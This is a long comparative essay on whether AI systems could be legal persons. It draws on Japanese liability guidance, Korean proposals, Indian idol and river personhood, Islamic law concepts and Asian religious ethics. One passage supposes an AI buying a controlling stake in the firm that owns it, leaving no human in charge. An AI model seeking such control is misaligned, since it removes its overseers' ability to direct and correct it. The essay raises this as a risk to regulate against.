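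Jones's register would help victims find a defendant, but it is a weak argument for legal personality because it could do this while robots remained legal objects. A vehicle register also lists someone to contact without making the car a legal person. Jones considers vehicles a poor comparison because they move only under human control, but self-driving cars have since weakened that objection. The Russian Grishin draft also relied on a register, but used it to make the robot a legal person with its own debts.

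### Who pays under Japanese law?

In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which gave the government a central coordinating role on AI and set out the responsibilities of the parties involved. The government's general policy is to rely on existing law and voluntary guidelines, and to add binding rules only where it cannot expect businesses to act on their own. Compensation for harm therefore depends mainly on the Civil Code and the Product Liability Act, which both predate modern AI.

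*Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), explains how those laws might apply and considers the liability of developers, providers and business users of AI. METI convened a study group of ten experts, including Ema, to prepare it. At the group's first meeting, in August 2025, members discussed whether to avoid calling the result "rules", since they meant to leave the legal concepts of fault and causation unchanged and courts would have the final say. The guidance therefore creates no new rules.

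Under Article 709 of the Civil Code, a victim who alleges negligence has to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm and failed in a duty to prevent it. This test is hard to apply if no human made the decision that caused the harm. The study group deals with the problem by distinguishing two ways of using AI.

"Assistive" AI helps a person who makes the final decision, so a court can ask whether that person took proper care. The group cites a 2018 case in which a driver followed a navigation system down a narrow road, where trees scratched the car. The Fukushima District Court rejected the driver's claim against the system's makers, because drivers have to judge for themselves whether a road is safe.

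"Substitute" AI takes the place of a human decision. For this category, the study group draws on two Supreme Court cases, from 1993 and 2003, about thieves who withdrew other people's money from cash machines. If a thief has the right card or passbook and PIN, the machine pays out without any clerk making a mistake, so the court looked at how carefully the bank had set up and managed the whole system. The study group would ask the same about a company that lets AI make decisions. A court would then not have to find a careless human at the moment of the harm or ask what the machine intended.

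In one of the group's examples, a company's customer service AI agent wrongly tells a customer that a product qualifies for a public subsidy, and the customer buys the product. The group asks whether the company was careless, as the Hangzhou court asked in the case of the invented campus.

The answer depends partly on how reliable the agent is. If the company has a good reason to let it answer alone, such as shorter waiting times, and the whole process is at least as reliable as an ordinary employee, the company's duty is to design and run that process properly. The process can include passing difficult questions to a human. If the agent is not reliable enough, a human has to check its answers, and the company may be liable when an employee passes on a wrong one.

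This means a company might install a very reliable AI agent, warn customers that it can make mistakes, and owe nothing when it does make one. If a human employee carelessly made the same mistake, the company would have to pay as the employer. Customers could therefore lose claims when companies replace staff with AI.

The group's example of an inspection system raises a similar problem. Suppose a factory uses AI that detects only 70 percent of foreign objects when it should be using a system that detects 90 percent, and someone is hurt by an object that any ordinary person would have noticed. The victim can show that the factory was careless but may not be able to show that the better system would have caught that object. The group considers awarding damages in proportion to the probability, as some courts did for victims of mercury poisoning at Minamata, but thinks this would rarely be suitable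 for AI.

If the law treated the AI like a human inspector, the victim would have an easier case, because missing such an obvious object would itself be careless. This is a better practical argument for giving AI legal personality than most, since it does not require the machine to have money. But a statute could also make companies liable for their AI's mistakes, as they are for their employees', while still treating the AI as a legal object.

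Robots are treated differently from standalone software. Japan's Product Liability Act makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but it covers only movable goods. That includes software that forms part of a robot but, unlike in the European Union, not software alone. In another of the group's examples, a language model built into a warehouse robot's troubleshooting system advises a worker to disable a battery safeguard, and an accident follows. The group thinks the manufacturer could be strictly liable even if the model ran on a separate server, because the robot and the model work as one system. If an unrelated chatbot gave the same advice, the victim would have to prove fault. China's Supreme People's Court also distinguishes physical machines from chatbots in this way.

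The group could not agree on how to treat software updates. Under Japanese law, whether a product is defective depends on its condition at delivery, so it is unclear what happens if an update introduces a dangerous fault a year later. One view is that the fault counts as a defect only if the robot already had a problem at delivery that made the update necessary. Another is that if everyone expected updates from the start, a court can consider the robot as it was after the latest one. A third suggestion was that delivery continues for as long as the robot is in use.

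### A person that somebody owns

The guidance treats AI as something that companies make and use, without asking whether it could also be a legal person. The Japanese economist Katsuhito Iwai argued in *Persons, Things and Corporations* (1999) that an ordinary company is both a person and a thing, although lawyers usually assume that nothing can be both. Shareholders own the company as a thing and can sell it, while the company itself, as a person, owns its factory and owes its debts. Iwai used this to explain why scholars had argued for so long about whether companies are real persons or convenient fictions. A company with one dominant shareholder is much like property. If several companies hold most of one another's shares, as in some Japanese business groups, no outside owner can control them, and each is much more like an independent person.

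Iwai was writing about companies, but the same structure could apply to AI. A firm could own an AI system that owned a bank account. This would settle what happens to a robot's money if its owner goes bankrupt, which the Grishin draft left unclear. The owner's creditors could take over the robot, much as they could take over shares in a company, but they could not take the money in its account before the robot's own creditors were paid.

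Iwai's theory also suggests a danger in letting an AI own property. The AI might buy a controlling stake in the company that owned it, and then no human would be in charge at either level, whereas companies that own one another are still run by human managers. To prevent this, a legislature would have to restrict what an AI could own, including through chains of other companies. The restriction would matter more for an AI with large earnings than for a delivery robot with an insurance fund.

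### Choi's case for personality

South Korea's Robot Basic Act bill appeared in 2017, the same year as the European Parliament's resolution on robots. According to Choi Kyoung-jin (2026), in *AI Legal Personality, Not "Like People" but "For People"*, the bill described robots as electronic persons, but the discussion then died down. South Korea's AI Basic Act did not take up the idea. Choi thinks the question deserves another look because technology that was imaginary in 2017 is becoming real. AI agents now make plans and use tools, and humanoid robots are about to enter factories and homes.

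Choi is a law professor at Gachon University and president of a Korean association for information law. In a column published on 21 October 2026, Choi rejects the idea that AI should be a legal person because it resembles human beings or is more intelligent than they are. Choi argues that intelligence cannot be the test, since newborn babies and unconscious people are legal persons. Choi also thinks that people invented legal personality rather than discovering it, and points out that the Latin *persona* originally meant an actor's mask. Choi concludes that a legislature should start from what it wants legal personality to achieve.

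Choi reasons from the legal status of companies and animals. Companies became legal persons because they greatly extend what people can do. Animals have gained some legal status partly because protecting them helps people to remain humane. Choi argues that the law could also give AI a legal status if this would similarly benefit humanity and there were good reasons for people and AI to live alongside each other.

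The comparison with companies is more useful than the one with animals. Germany's Civil Code has declared since 1990 that animals are not things, as Choi notes. Animals there still cannot own property or owe damages, so a similar declaration about AI would do little for the purposes that interest Choi most.

One purpose of giving AI systems legal personality is to settle who is responsible for what they do. Choi thinks AI systems that judge and act in place of people should meet humane standards, such as respecting others' dignity and taking care of the weak. Legal personality could help by creating a legal person to bear those duties and answer for breaking them. Victims might well prefer a single defendant to a dispute among a developer, a provider and a user who each deny being careless, but that defendant would need enough money to compensate them.

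Under Choi's second purpose, the law could assign the income from an AI's work to the AI, then use it to compensate people the AI harmed. Alternatively, the law could set aside part of the income to help people adapt to AI, including workers whose jobs AI replaces. Choi asks whether such arrangements are needed and does not draft a scheme, but suggests that people who think these questions through may conclude that AI needs legal personality for humanity's sake.

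Suppose an AI translation service earns 1 billion won a year and the law reserves 100 million of it for retraining translators. The service's owner would be 100 million won poorer, as they would be under a 10 percent tax on revenue. A tax would probably be simpler, and the government could spend the money on whichever workers needed it most. Keeping the money in the AI's name could protect it if the owner went bankrupt, but so could an ordinary compensation fund. It is unclear what legal personality would add, as with Shi Guanbin's Chinese proposal to use a robot's earnings.

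Choi acknowledges that much remains undecided. A legislature could give AI a limited status like that of animals, create a special type of company for it, or invent a new kind of legal person. Choi considers fitting the new status into existing law harder and more important than inventing it, and wants thorough debate and social agreement first. Choi accepts that AI might have to become the full legal equal of human beings in the very distant future, but the practical case for legal personality does not depend on that.

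### Which copy is the person?

Choi also raises a problem that most proposals for electronic persons do not address. The legal personality of humans assumes one body and one life, but an AI model can run as millions of copies at once in a data centre. Copying the file that contains its weights, or parameters, produces two of the "same" being. A robot's body may be in a kitchen while the software that controls it runs elsewhere on the network. If many systems are connected, it may be unclear where one ends and the next begins. Choi asks whether the law would have to design a new form of legal personality for such beings.

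Each obvious answer has drawbacks. If the set of weights is the person, all its copies share the same property and debts. This might work for a model that only one company runs. But if a thousand unrelated firms download a model with public weights, a bad contract made by one firm's copy would put the other firms' copies in debt. It is also unclear whether a slight change to the weights would create a new person, so a company could try to escape a debt by retraining the model.

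If every running copy is a person, one copy's mistakes do not affect the others, but a copy that owes money may exist for only a few minutes. A customer could win a claim against a copy that stopped existing when the conversation ended. The copy's owner could also start ten thousand more copies, each with an empty account.

The robot's body is easier to count and harder to duplicate. It would suit a delivery robot that injures a pedestrian, because witnesses could identify the body. But if one system controls a whole fleet, the bodies would be separate persons even though the same software made all their decisions. This approach also leaves out AI agents with no body, which do much of the work Choi has in mind.

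A legislature could avoid these difficulties by granting legal personhood to an entry in a register instead of to the software. The entry would have a name, an address and a fund, and the law would treat anything software did under that name as the entry's own act. The owner could update the model or run more copies without changing who owed the debts, just as a company remains the same legal person when its employees leave. Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei's proposal for China included a broadly similar register. But a registered fund that does business through software closely resembles a company that does the same, so this solution supports Choi's option of a special type of company more than a wholly new kind of person.

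A legislature can use a register to decide which entity owes a debt, but a register would not solve the problem if AI systems had moral status, because which entity suffers is not a matter of convention. If a model had interests, somebody would need to know whether they belonged to the weights, to each running copy or to something else before deciding whether deleting one copy harmed anyone.

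## Can the legal personality of idols, rivers and endowments extend to AI?

Indian law has long recognized legal persons that cannot think, speak or move. A Hindu idol can own land, pay tax and go to court through a human manager, and in 2017 a state court gave two rivers a similar status. Islamic law has the *waqf*, a charitable endowment that can hold property for centuries under successive managers. These institutions look like promising precedents for AI because an idol does not have to be shown to be intelligent before it can own a temple.

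### An idol changes house

The leading case on idols began with a family quarrel in Calcutta. Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy Hindu, installed an idol in his house and left money for its worship when he died in 1846. In 1888 his adopted son, Jadulal, dedicated a building to the idol. Under the deed, nobody could remove the idol unless the family provided another building worth at least as much. Jadulal's three sons later took year-long turns conducting the worship, and Pramatha moved the idol to his own house when his turn came. In 1917 his brother Pradyumna objected that the deed forbade this.

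In *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick* (1925), the Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for British India, treated it as settled law that a Hindu idol is a "juristic entity" that can sue and be sued. Its custodian, the *shebait*, has powers like those of a manager of an infant heir's estate. One lawyer had argued in the lower court that the idols were simply the property of one man, Jadulal, and admitted when pressed that Jadulal could therefore have thrown them into the river. The Privy Council rejected this argument and held that a custodian has no power to destroy or degrade the idol.

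The judges read the deed as giving the idol a building without giving anyone the idol, so the idol did not have to stay there. They held that the court must respect the idol's will about its location, and that its guardian expressed that will, provided the guardian conducted the worship properly.

This made Pramatha both a party to the quarrel and, during his year, the idol's representative. The judges noticed that nobody had represented the idol separately, although the result could seriously affect its interests. They sent the case back and advised the lower court to appoint a disinterested "next friend" to speak for the idol. They also wanted the women of the family to join the case, because they had a right to worship the idol but not to manage it.

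### What exactly is the person?

Later Indian courts have distinguished the legal person from both the stone and the god. Ganguli (2024), in *Recognising generative and autonomous AI as a 'juridical person'*, summarizes the main decisions. In *Devkinandan v Muralidhar*, the Supreme Court held that an idol owns the temple's property but that the worshippers are the true beneficiaries, because people give to idols for devotees' spiritual good, not to enrich God. In *Yogendra Nath Naskar*, the court held that the state could tax an idol's income through its *shebaits*. It added that no supernatural being can be a person in law, and that a deity is a legal person only as the symbol of the purpose for which a donor gave the property.

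The Supreme Court developed this reasoning in 2019, in a dispute over a site in Ayodhya that many Hindus revere as the birthplace of the god Ram. A mosque had stood there until a Hindu crowd demolished it in 1992. In 1989, a retired judge had filed a suit as next friend of two plaintiffs, the deity Ram Virajman and the birthplace itself. The court recognized the deity, but not the land, as a juristic person. It awarded the site for a temple and ordered the government to provide land for a mosque elsewhere.

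The court explained why the law recognizes such persons. Open's *The Eternity of the Deity* quotes its account of how English judges in colonial India adopted the doctrine when they had to decide disputes over land that Hindus had dedicated to idols. One danger was that managers would run the land badly or dispose of it. If the idol owns the land, a manager who sells it for private gain is selling somebody else's property.

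Ganguli reports that the court said a juristic person does not automatically get a full set of rights, and that the reasons for creating it determine which rights it has. This view is close to Kurki's bundle theory. It also helps answer the worry in the 2018 open letter to the European Commission that a robot with legal personality would acquire human rights. Idols have been legal persons in India for well over a century without acquiring them. In 2018 a lawyer told the Supreme Court that a temple deity had constitutional rights too, and the only judge who addressed the claim rejected it.

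The court declined to recognize the birthplace at Ayodhya as a legal person because of how this would affect other people. In The Tribune, Prakash quotes its explanation that if the land were a person, every competing claim to own it would disappear purely because of the devotees' faith. The judges warned against turning juristic personality into a "Trojan horse". Singh (2025), in *Juristic Personhood and Property*, argues that recognizing an idol as a person really awards rights to the community behind it. If so, recognizing the deity at Ayodhya also favoured one group over another, though less openly than recognizing the land would have done.

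### Two rivers and three guardians

On 20 March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, a state in the Himalayas, declared the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna to be legal persons. According to UNEP's summary of the case, the petitioner had complained that two state governments had failed to set up a board to manage the Ganges. The judges noted the rivers' significance for Hindus, cited the decisions on idols, and concluded that the rivers could have the same status. *Indian Court Recognizes Rivers as Legal Entities* (Narain, 2017) points out that the ruling came five days after New Zealand's parliament passed a bill recognizing the Whanganui River as a legal entity.

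The court named three officials to act *in loco parentis*, in the place of a parent, for the rivers: the state's chief secretary, its advocate general, and the director of Namami Gange, a national project to clean the Ganges. SCC Online reports that the judges called them the rivers' "human face", with a duty to protect the rivers' health and well-being.

The state government did not want the job. According to Bar and Bench, it told the Supreme Court that it was unclear who would have to compensate people after a flood, and that the rivers also ran through other states, where Uttarakhand had no authority. Firstpost's *SC stays Uttarakhand HC order declaring rivers Ganga and Yamuna* (2017) describes the first concern more specifically, as whether flood victims could claim the money from the chief secretary.

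On 7 July 2017 the Supreme Court suspended the ruling while it considered the appeal. Its two-sentence order in *The State of Uttarakhand & Ors. v. Mohd. Salim & Ors* (2017) gives no reasons, so it does not establish that a river cannot be a person. But it removed the legal effect of the best-known Indian attempt to extend the doctrine beyond idols.

### The analogy with AI

Ganguli, who runs an intellectual property consultancy in Mumbai, thinks the reasoning of the Ayodhya judgment could cover "generative and autonomous AI". In that judgment, India's Supreme Court cited the jurist Salmond's view that the rights of artificial persons ultimately serve human interests. Ganguli argues that the law should also recognize generative AI as a juristic person because it has large effects on the economy and society. The main benefit Ganguli describes is that an AI could then apply for a patent in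 its own name. Ganguli leaves the division of liability among the AI, its creators and its operators to later regulation.

Indian lawyers could use the judgment's concepts to make AI a juristic person, but they would still need a reason to do so. An idol needed to own the temple's land because otherwise a manager might have sold it. It is not clear whom a company would cheat by owning the patents on inventions made by an AI it runs. And if Singh is right about idols, recognizing an AI would in practice give rights to whoever is behind it, usually a company that already has legal personality.

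The biggest difference between an idol and an AI is that an AI can act on its own. If a *shebait*, the idol's guardian, leases temple land too cheaply, a court can ask whether the *shebait* was honest and careful, because the idol's "will" is just a human being's decision. Uvarkin says much the same about companies in Russia. But if an AI purchasing agent signs a bad contract, its guardian may hear of it only afterwards. An idol has a guardian because it can't act for itself, so an AI's guardian would have a different job, supervising a machine that does a great deal by itself.

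Rivers are a closer match to AI in this respect, since they cause harm that nobody decided on. Uttarakhand's question about who is liable for floods also arises when a self-driving car hits someone. A river has no money to pay damages, and making its guardians pay would hold them liable for something they may not be able to control. An operator serving as an AI's guardian would have more control than the chief secretary has over a river, because it can test the system, restrict what it does and switch it off. But the more control the guardian has, the easier it is to hold the guardian liable under ordinary law, without making the AI a person.

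Choosing the guardian would also be hard. The company that built an AI would know the most about it, but would have its own interests in whether the AI is retired and who bears a loss. A court could appoint a disinterested next friend, as the Privy Council advised for the Mullicks' idol, but that person would need to know what was good for the AI. Religious custom sets this out in detail for an idol. A passage the Privy Council quoted from an earlier case describes worshippers offering the idol food and flowers, changing its clothes and putting it to rest, as servants would do for the master of a house. No comparable custom exists for a language model, and it is uncertain whether one has any interests to protect.

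In another part of the Ayodhya judgment, the Supreme Court of India (2019) said that a secular court should accept the faith of worshippers and not choose between interpretations of theology. An Indian court could likewise make an AI a person without deciding whether it is conscious. But the court can avoid deciding whether a god exists because the idol's status benefits the worshippers, and nobody doubts that they exist. The doctrine is therefore useful to people with instrumental reasons for AI personality, but not to someone who thinks that an AI deserves rights for its own sake, since that depends on what the AI is like.

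Idol law offers a precedent for using a registered fund to solve Choi's problem of copies. If the legal person is a purpose rather than a piece of stone, worshippers can replace a broken idol without changing who owns the temple. But then the fund would be the legal person, and the AI, like the stone, would not be.

Some scholars doubt that the law on idols can support any general theory. *Courting the Divine* (2024), a conference paper on Hindu deities, argues that the deity has a unique place in Indian society that no Western theory of legal personality can justify, and that colonial judges applied such theories hastily. The case of the rivers gives this doubt some support. The Uttarakhand judges borrowed the idea of guardians from the law on idols, but an idol usually has an endowment that can pay its debts, and the Ganges apparently had none.

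### What India's scholars and officials say about AI

Other Indian scholars are warier than Ganguli. Sangam, who teaches law in Lucknow, accepts that legal personality for AI may have some emotional or economic appeal but warns that the creators of AI systems could abuse it. Chaudhary observes in *Artificial Intelligence* that no law in force recognizes AI as a legal entity, but thinks lawyers urgently need to settle the question.

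The Indian government has approached AI as something that people and companies must answer for. A committee appointed by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and chaired by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). It concluded that existing laws can deal with many of the risks and that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage. It recommended "graded" liability, which depends on what someone does in developing or using an AI system, how risky the system is, and how much care they took. It also wanted humans to have final control over AI systems as far as possible.

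The committee came closest to the question of legal status when it discussed the Information Technology Act of 2000. The act gives "intermediaries", such as telecom companies and search engines, immunity for content that others send through them, if they do not start the transmission, choose who receives it or change its contents. The committee thought this immunity would probably not cover many AI systems that write or alter content. It wanted parliament to amend the act to clarify how the law classifies AI systems and "what their obligations are".

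That phrase is almost certainly shorthand for the duties of the companies behind AI systems, though read literally it gives duties to the systems themselves. The committee elsewhere assigns responsibility to developers, deployers and users. The government's own summary, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), also describes liability as falling on those who build and use AI. The committee said that highly autonomous agents might require rethinking current approaches, but it suggested human checks at critical points, monitoring and audit trails, and did not propose a new kind of legal person.

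### Owing without understanding

Abideen and Ghani point out in *The Concept of Legal Personality* that classical Islamic jurists had no term for legal personality. But the jurists had two concepts that serve much of the same purpose, *ahliyya* (capacity) and *dhimma*, an imaginary place that holds a person's obligations. If a merchant borrows 100 dinars, the debt is in the merchant's *dhimma* and not in the coins, so the merchant still owes it after a thief takes the money.

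The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists within the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, defined *ahliyya* in its *Resolution No. 261 (6/26) The Effect of psychological Illness on Legal aptitude* (2025) and divided it into two kinds. *Ahliyyat al-wujub* is the capacity to bear rights and obligations, roughly legal personality. *Ahliyyat al-ada'* is the capacity of performance, roughly what European lawyers call legal capacity, and it requires an intellect that can understand what the law demands and a body that can carry it out.

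A newborn has the first capacity but not the second, much as in Western law. If a small child breaks a neighbour's jar, the child owes its price, and the guardian pays it out of the child's property. Under Islamic law, then, someone can owe a debt without understanding what a debt is. A robot that owned a compensation fund would be in a similar position, if it could have a *dhimma*.

Whether *dhimma* could extend to AI depends on where the concept comes from. Harvard Law School's *ILSS* (2025) summarizes a talk by Rami Koujah, a historian of Islamic law, who traces the word from the tribes of pre-Islamic Arabia to the law of a growing market economy, and then to a theology based on a covenant with God. If people have a *dhimma* because God made a covenant with humanity, a machine cannot have one. If it is mainly a device jurists developed to track commercial debts, jurists have more freedom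 to extend it. Koujah's subtitle, "From Artifact to Ontology", suggests that the practical use came first.

### The endowment and the trading slave

The *waqf* is the obvious example of something nonhuman that seems to have rights. To create one, an owner permanently dedicates property to a purpose, such as a row of shops to running a hospital. The owner's heirs then cannot inherit the shops, and a manager collects the rents and passes them to the hospital. The classical schools of law disagreed about whether the shops then belonged to God, the founder or the beneficiaries. But somebody had to own them, because jurists thought a right could not exist without a holder. Arafa (2023) explains that the holder must be capable of enjoying the right, or be presumed capable by law.

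When the manager borrows money to repair the shops' roof, some modern jurists say that the *waqf* owes it, because the *waqf* has its own *dhimma*. Others reply that in classical law the manager owed the money and could recover it from the rents, so there was always a human debtor. Egypt and Saudi Arabia have settled the question in practice by listing endowments among the juridical persons in their civil codes.

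A *waqf* has the same limits as an idol as a model for AI personhood, since it holds property for a purpose and human beings do everything for it. An AI could perhaps help to run the endowment, but that raises a stricter form of Solum's question of whether an AI could serve as a trustee, because the manager of a *waqf* needs the capacity of performance.

A slave with permission to trade is a better comparison for AI, because the slave acted. Islamic law treated slaves as property but also as human beings with religious duties. A master could authorize a slave to do business, and the schools of law disagreed about what happened if the business failed. Hanafi jurists let the creditors have the slave sold unless the master paid the debts. Shafi'i jurists let creditors collect only from the money in the business and the slave's earnings, and the slave had to pay the rest after gaining freedom.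 Rybin has used the similar Roman arrangement as a model for AI in Russia.

The Hanafi rule would give someone dealing with a robot more security than the Roman *peculium* did, since an unpaid supplier could force a sale of the robot as well as take its funds. This would work for a delivery robot worth a million roubles, but it would be nearly useless against a software agent, because nobody would pay much for a copy when the owner could make another for almost nothing. The problem with the Shafi'i rule is that an AI has no prospect of being freed and then earning the money it owes.

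On the Hanafi view, a master's permission lifted a restriction on a capacity that the slave already had as a rational human being. If an AI lacks that capacity, its owner's permission cannot supply it. Shafi'i jurists thought of the permission more as appointing an agent, but an agent in Islamic law must also be of sound mind.

### What Muslim jurists say about AI

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy took up AI at a session in Doha in May 2025. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) holds that developing and using AI is permissible by default, subject to conditions such as a lawful purpose, transparency and the protection of rights. The academy recommended a study of whether AI could be a legal person but did not decide the question.

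*Kerangka Fiqh Bagi Kecerdasan Buatan Dalam Islam* (Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 33 papers that the academy received and found that most contributors refused to recognize AI as a legal subject because it lacks *ahliyya*. Reason, intention and free will are conditions of accountability in Islamic law, so the majority kept responsibility with human beings. The academy left the matter open even though most of its contributors agreed. Its resolutions are influential opinions and do not bind governments.

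The majority's argument is strongest against letting an AI make contracts for itself, because the capacity of performance requires understanding. It is weaker against letting an AI hold property, since a newborn can do so without understanding anything. To rule out AIs holding property as well, the majority would need to show that only human beings can have a *dhimma*. Those who accept that a *waqf* has one cannot claim this, but they could still argue that a *waqf* serves a charitable purpose that needs a permanent owner, and that no such need exists for AI.

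Writers in the United Arab Emirates and Iran have defended a limited legal personality for AI. One proposal would give autonomous robots an incomplete capacity of performance, like that of older children. In Islamic law, a child who has reached the age of discernment can accept a gift alone but generally needs a guardian's approval for a sale. An AI agent that needed approval for every purchase would be of little use. A guardian could approve a class of purchases in advance, but this would be hard to distinguish from an owner configuring a tool.

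In *Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System*, Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati (2026) consider smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, and ask whether an autonomous AI can have the capacity that Islamic contract law requires. For many transactions, a court could avoid the question by treating the software as a tool of the people who made the contract, as the American rules on electronic agents do.

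### Sophia's citizenship

In October 2017, the host of a session at an investment conference in Riyadh announced that Saudi Arabia had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot built by the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. The news spread widely, and scholars such as Guo in China cited it as a precedent for electronic persons. Critics pointed out that Saudi women at the time needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad.

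Tavawalla and Senthilnathan (2018) report the citizenship as a fact in *Can artificial intelligence be given legal rights and duties?*, but also state that no law in force recognizes AI as a legal person. Chaudhary does the same. The two statements are hard to reconcile if the citizenship was real, because a citizen has rights and duties towards a state, and only a legal person can have those.

Sophia's Saudi citizenship was very probably symbolic. No decree or change to the nationality law seems to have accompanied the announcement, and the usual conditions for naturalization, such as years of lawful residence, make little sense for a robot. Sophia is not known to have owned property, sued anybody or used any other right of a Saudi citizen. Hanson Robotics continued to own the robot, which it could not lawfully do with a person, and to take it to events abroad.

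Saudi Arabia could give a robot legal personality by statute, as it has done for companies. But more than seven years after the announcement in Riyadh, the jurists of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, which is based in Jeddah, still thought that the legal personality of AI needed a study.

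## Do Confucian, Buddhist, Shinto and African ideas of personhood support rights for AI?

While courts and jurists mostly ask what legal status an AI has, philosophers and religious thinkers have asked whether it could have moral status, meaning that people could wrong the machine itself and not just its owner. Their arguments don't bind courts.

Suppose a family has lived with a companion robot for ten years. It has played with the children and reminded their grandfather to take his pills. Now it keeps falling over, the manufacturer no longer repairs it, and the family wants to throw it away. The law allows this because it treats the robot as their property, but would they be wronging the robot?

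Some writers on these questions belong to the traditions they discuss, and others borrow from them. Western philosophers have sometimes noticed similarities to these traditions only after developing their own ideas. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, as saying that the connections between his work and Confucianism, Buddhism, Taoism and Shinto were unplanned and that other philosophers had pointed them out.

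### Confucian rites in place of rights

Confucians think people become fully human through their relationships. Their central virtue is *ren*, or humaneness, which people practise partly through *li*, or rites. These rites include everyday courtesies such as handshakes as well as religious ceremonies.

Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler, who teach business ethics in the United States, use these ideas to argue that robots should have roles and duties but no rights. They define a rite as a series of acts through which people recognize the value of what they are doing together. Those who perform their part in it well deserve respect because of that part. Robots increasingly work in teams with people, so Kim and Strudler think robots could have parts too.

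They borrow an example from the philosopher Craig Ihara. If a basketball player fails to pass to an unguarded teammate, the whole team can complain, but the teammate has no personal right to the ball. Similarly, an engineer who recklessly endangers a rescue robot fails in a duty to the project but does not violate the robot's rights. Kicking the robot to test its balance may be part of the job, while kicking it for fun would corrupt the engineer's character.

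Kim and Strudler prefer rites because they think rights turn partners into adversaries. Someone who cites a right not to wash the dishes is treating their spouse like a stranger. They also don't assume that humans must always be in charge. A warehouse robot could have legitimate authority over workers if it used that authority competently for everyone's benefit.

But rights matter most when relationships go wrong. Kim and Strudler accept that their model suits families and teams, and that people should fall back on individual rights elsewhere. A robot with interests of its own would need protection mainly from people who did not treat it as a teammate. If it had duties but no rights, its position would be much like a slave's.

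One can also argue on Confucian grounds that robots should be excluded from rites altogether, because rites need sincere feeling. Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, held that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm, and that humaneness grows out of this feeling. Confucius despised people who only pretended to be virtuous. A robot that bows without feeling respect seems to have the same fault.

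Kim and Strudler concede that current robots lack the mental and emotional capacities to take part in rites. They think future robots could have these capacities if mental states are defined by what they do, a view called functionalism. For readers who reject functionalism, they add that a hypocrite's fault is pretending to have feelings, which a robot need not do. This argument is stronger for a rescue robot than for a companion robot, which manufacturers often design to seem affectionate. Kim and Strudler also argue that people degrade themselves by mistreating machines made in their own image, but this reason to behave well is based on human dignity rather than the machines' interests.

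In the *Book of Rites*, a Confucian classic, Confucius asked a disciple to bury his dog when it died. He was too poor to have an old carriage cover to wrap it in, so he gave his own mat to keep its head out of the dirt, though the dog had no right to the mat. A Confucian family might likewise owe their robot a decent farewell, especially in front of the children, but they wouldn't have to keep the robot.

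### Buddhists on suffering and the self

Buddhists traditionally deny that anyone has a permanent self and see a person as a changing stream of physical and mental events. Someone who accepts this can't exclude robots from personhood for lacking a soul, since humans lack one too. But a robot might have no mental events, so the doctrine does not establish that it is a person.

The more important question for Buddhists is whether the robot can suffer. An essay in Tricycle, an American Buddhist magazine, explains that traditional Buddhist ethics bases morally relevant personhood on the capacity to suffer, and argues that AI systems are not sentient beings of the kind humans are. This reasoning is close to the usual Western argument about AI welfare.

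According to a reader's comment under Hughes's 2021 review of *The Ethics of AI and Robotics*, the Dalai Lama thought, in a conversation with the neuroscientist Francisco Varela, that a sentient being might be embodied in a complex enough computer if the machine could support a stream of consciousness. This leaves open how anyone could tell whether a particular machine supported one.

James Hughes, an American sociologist and former Buddhist monk, thinks an AI would need craving and ignorance to be sentient in the Buddhist sense, Buddhistdoor Global reports. An engineer who built a sentient AI would therefore have created a being that suffers, and if it could never reach enlightenment, it could never escape that suffering. This is an argument against building such a machine, whatever rights it would have once built.

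Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok and the author of the book Hughes reviewed, has a more hopeful ideal. In an interview with the podcast The Good Robot, Hongladarom discussed the book's term "machine enlightenment", which describes a machine that combines technical excellence with ethical excellence, including a commitment to relieving suffering. The ideal is mainly about what machines should do for others. But an enlightened machine might still be owed something, since Buddhists count killing an enlightened person among the gravest wrongs.

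On this view, throwing away the family's robot doesn't wrong it if it can't suffer. The family may still grieve, but a Buddhist teacher would probably treat their grief as a problem of attachment. If the robot can suffer, its ten years of service matter much less than how it would experience being neglected or taken apart, and a newly bought robot with the same capacities would deserve the same concern.

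### Shinto and the robot dogs

Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, concerns gods or spirits called *kami*, which may inhabit mountains, trees and other things. Many writers believe this makes the Japanese readier to accept robots as fellow beings. MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* quotes Osamu Tezuka, who created the cartoon robot Astro Boy, as saying that robots meet "simply quiet acceptance" in Japan because people there do not set themselves apart from the world around them. Robertson, the anthropologist who spoke about Paro's family register, has written that robots are living things "within the Shinto universe".

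The Japanese philosopher Makoto Kureha criticizes this theory in *The Japanese and Robots* (2021). Kureha traces it to a 1973 speech by the anthropologist Tadao Umesao, who told an industrial design conference in Kyoto that the gods now lived in buildings, machines and tools as well as in nature. Another anthropologist, Takuji Okuno, was using the term "techno-animism" by 1983. Japan does have much older legends about tools that acquire spirits, but those tools often took revenge on people.

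In *Robot Companions*, the anthropologist Gygi makes a related criticism from outside the tradition. Gygi argues that the picture of Shinto as a gentle religion of nature owes a lot to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s, and that talk of techno-animism repeats the government's efforts to brand Japan as a robot kingdom. Many factories held consecration ceremonies for new robots in the early 1980s but dropped the practice as robots became common, which suggests that the workers did not think of every robot as sacred.

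Kureha also points out that people can believe a thing has a spirit and still mistreat it. People hit malfunctioning televisions, and in one study children abused a robot even though they saw it as humanlike. Surveys give some support to the claim that Japanese people are more willing to attribute souls to things, but much less to the claim that they are friendlier to robots. Animism therefore seems a weak basis for predicting that Japan would give robots rights.

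The best real example of the family's situation is that of people who owned AIBO, a robot dog that Sony introduced in 1999. Sony discontinued it in 2006 and stopped servicing it, which distressed many owners. A former Sony employee set up a repair company and asked a Buddhist priest, Ōi Bungen, to hold memorial services for AIBOs that were beyond repair.
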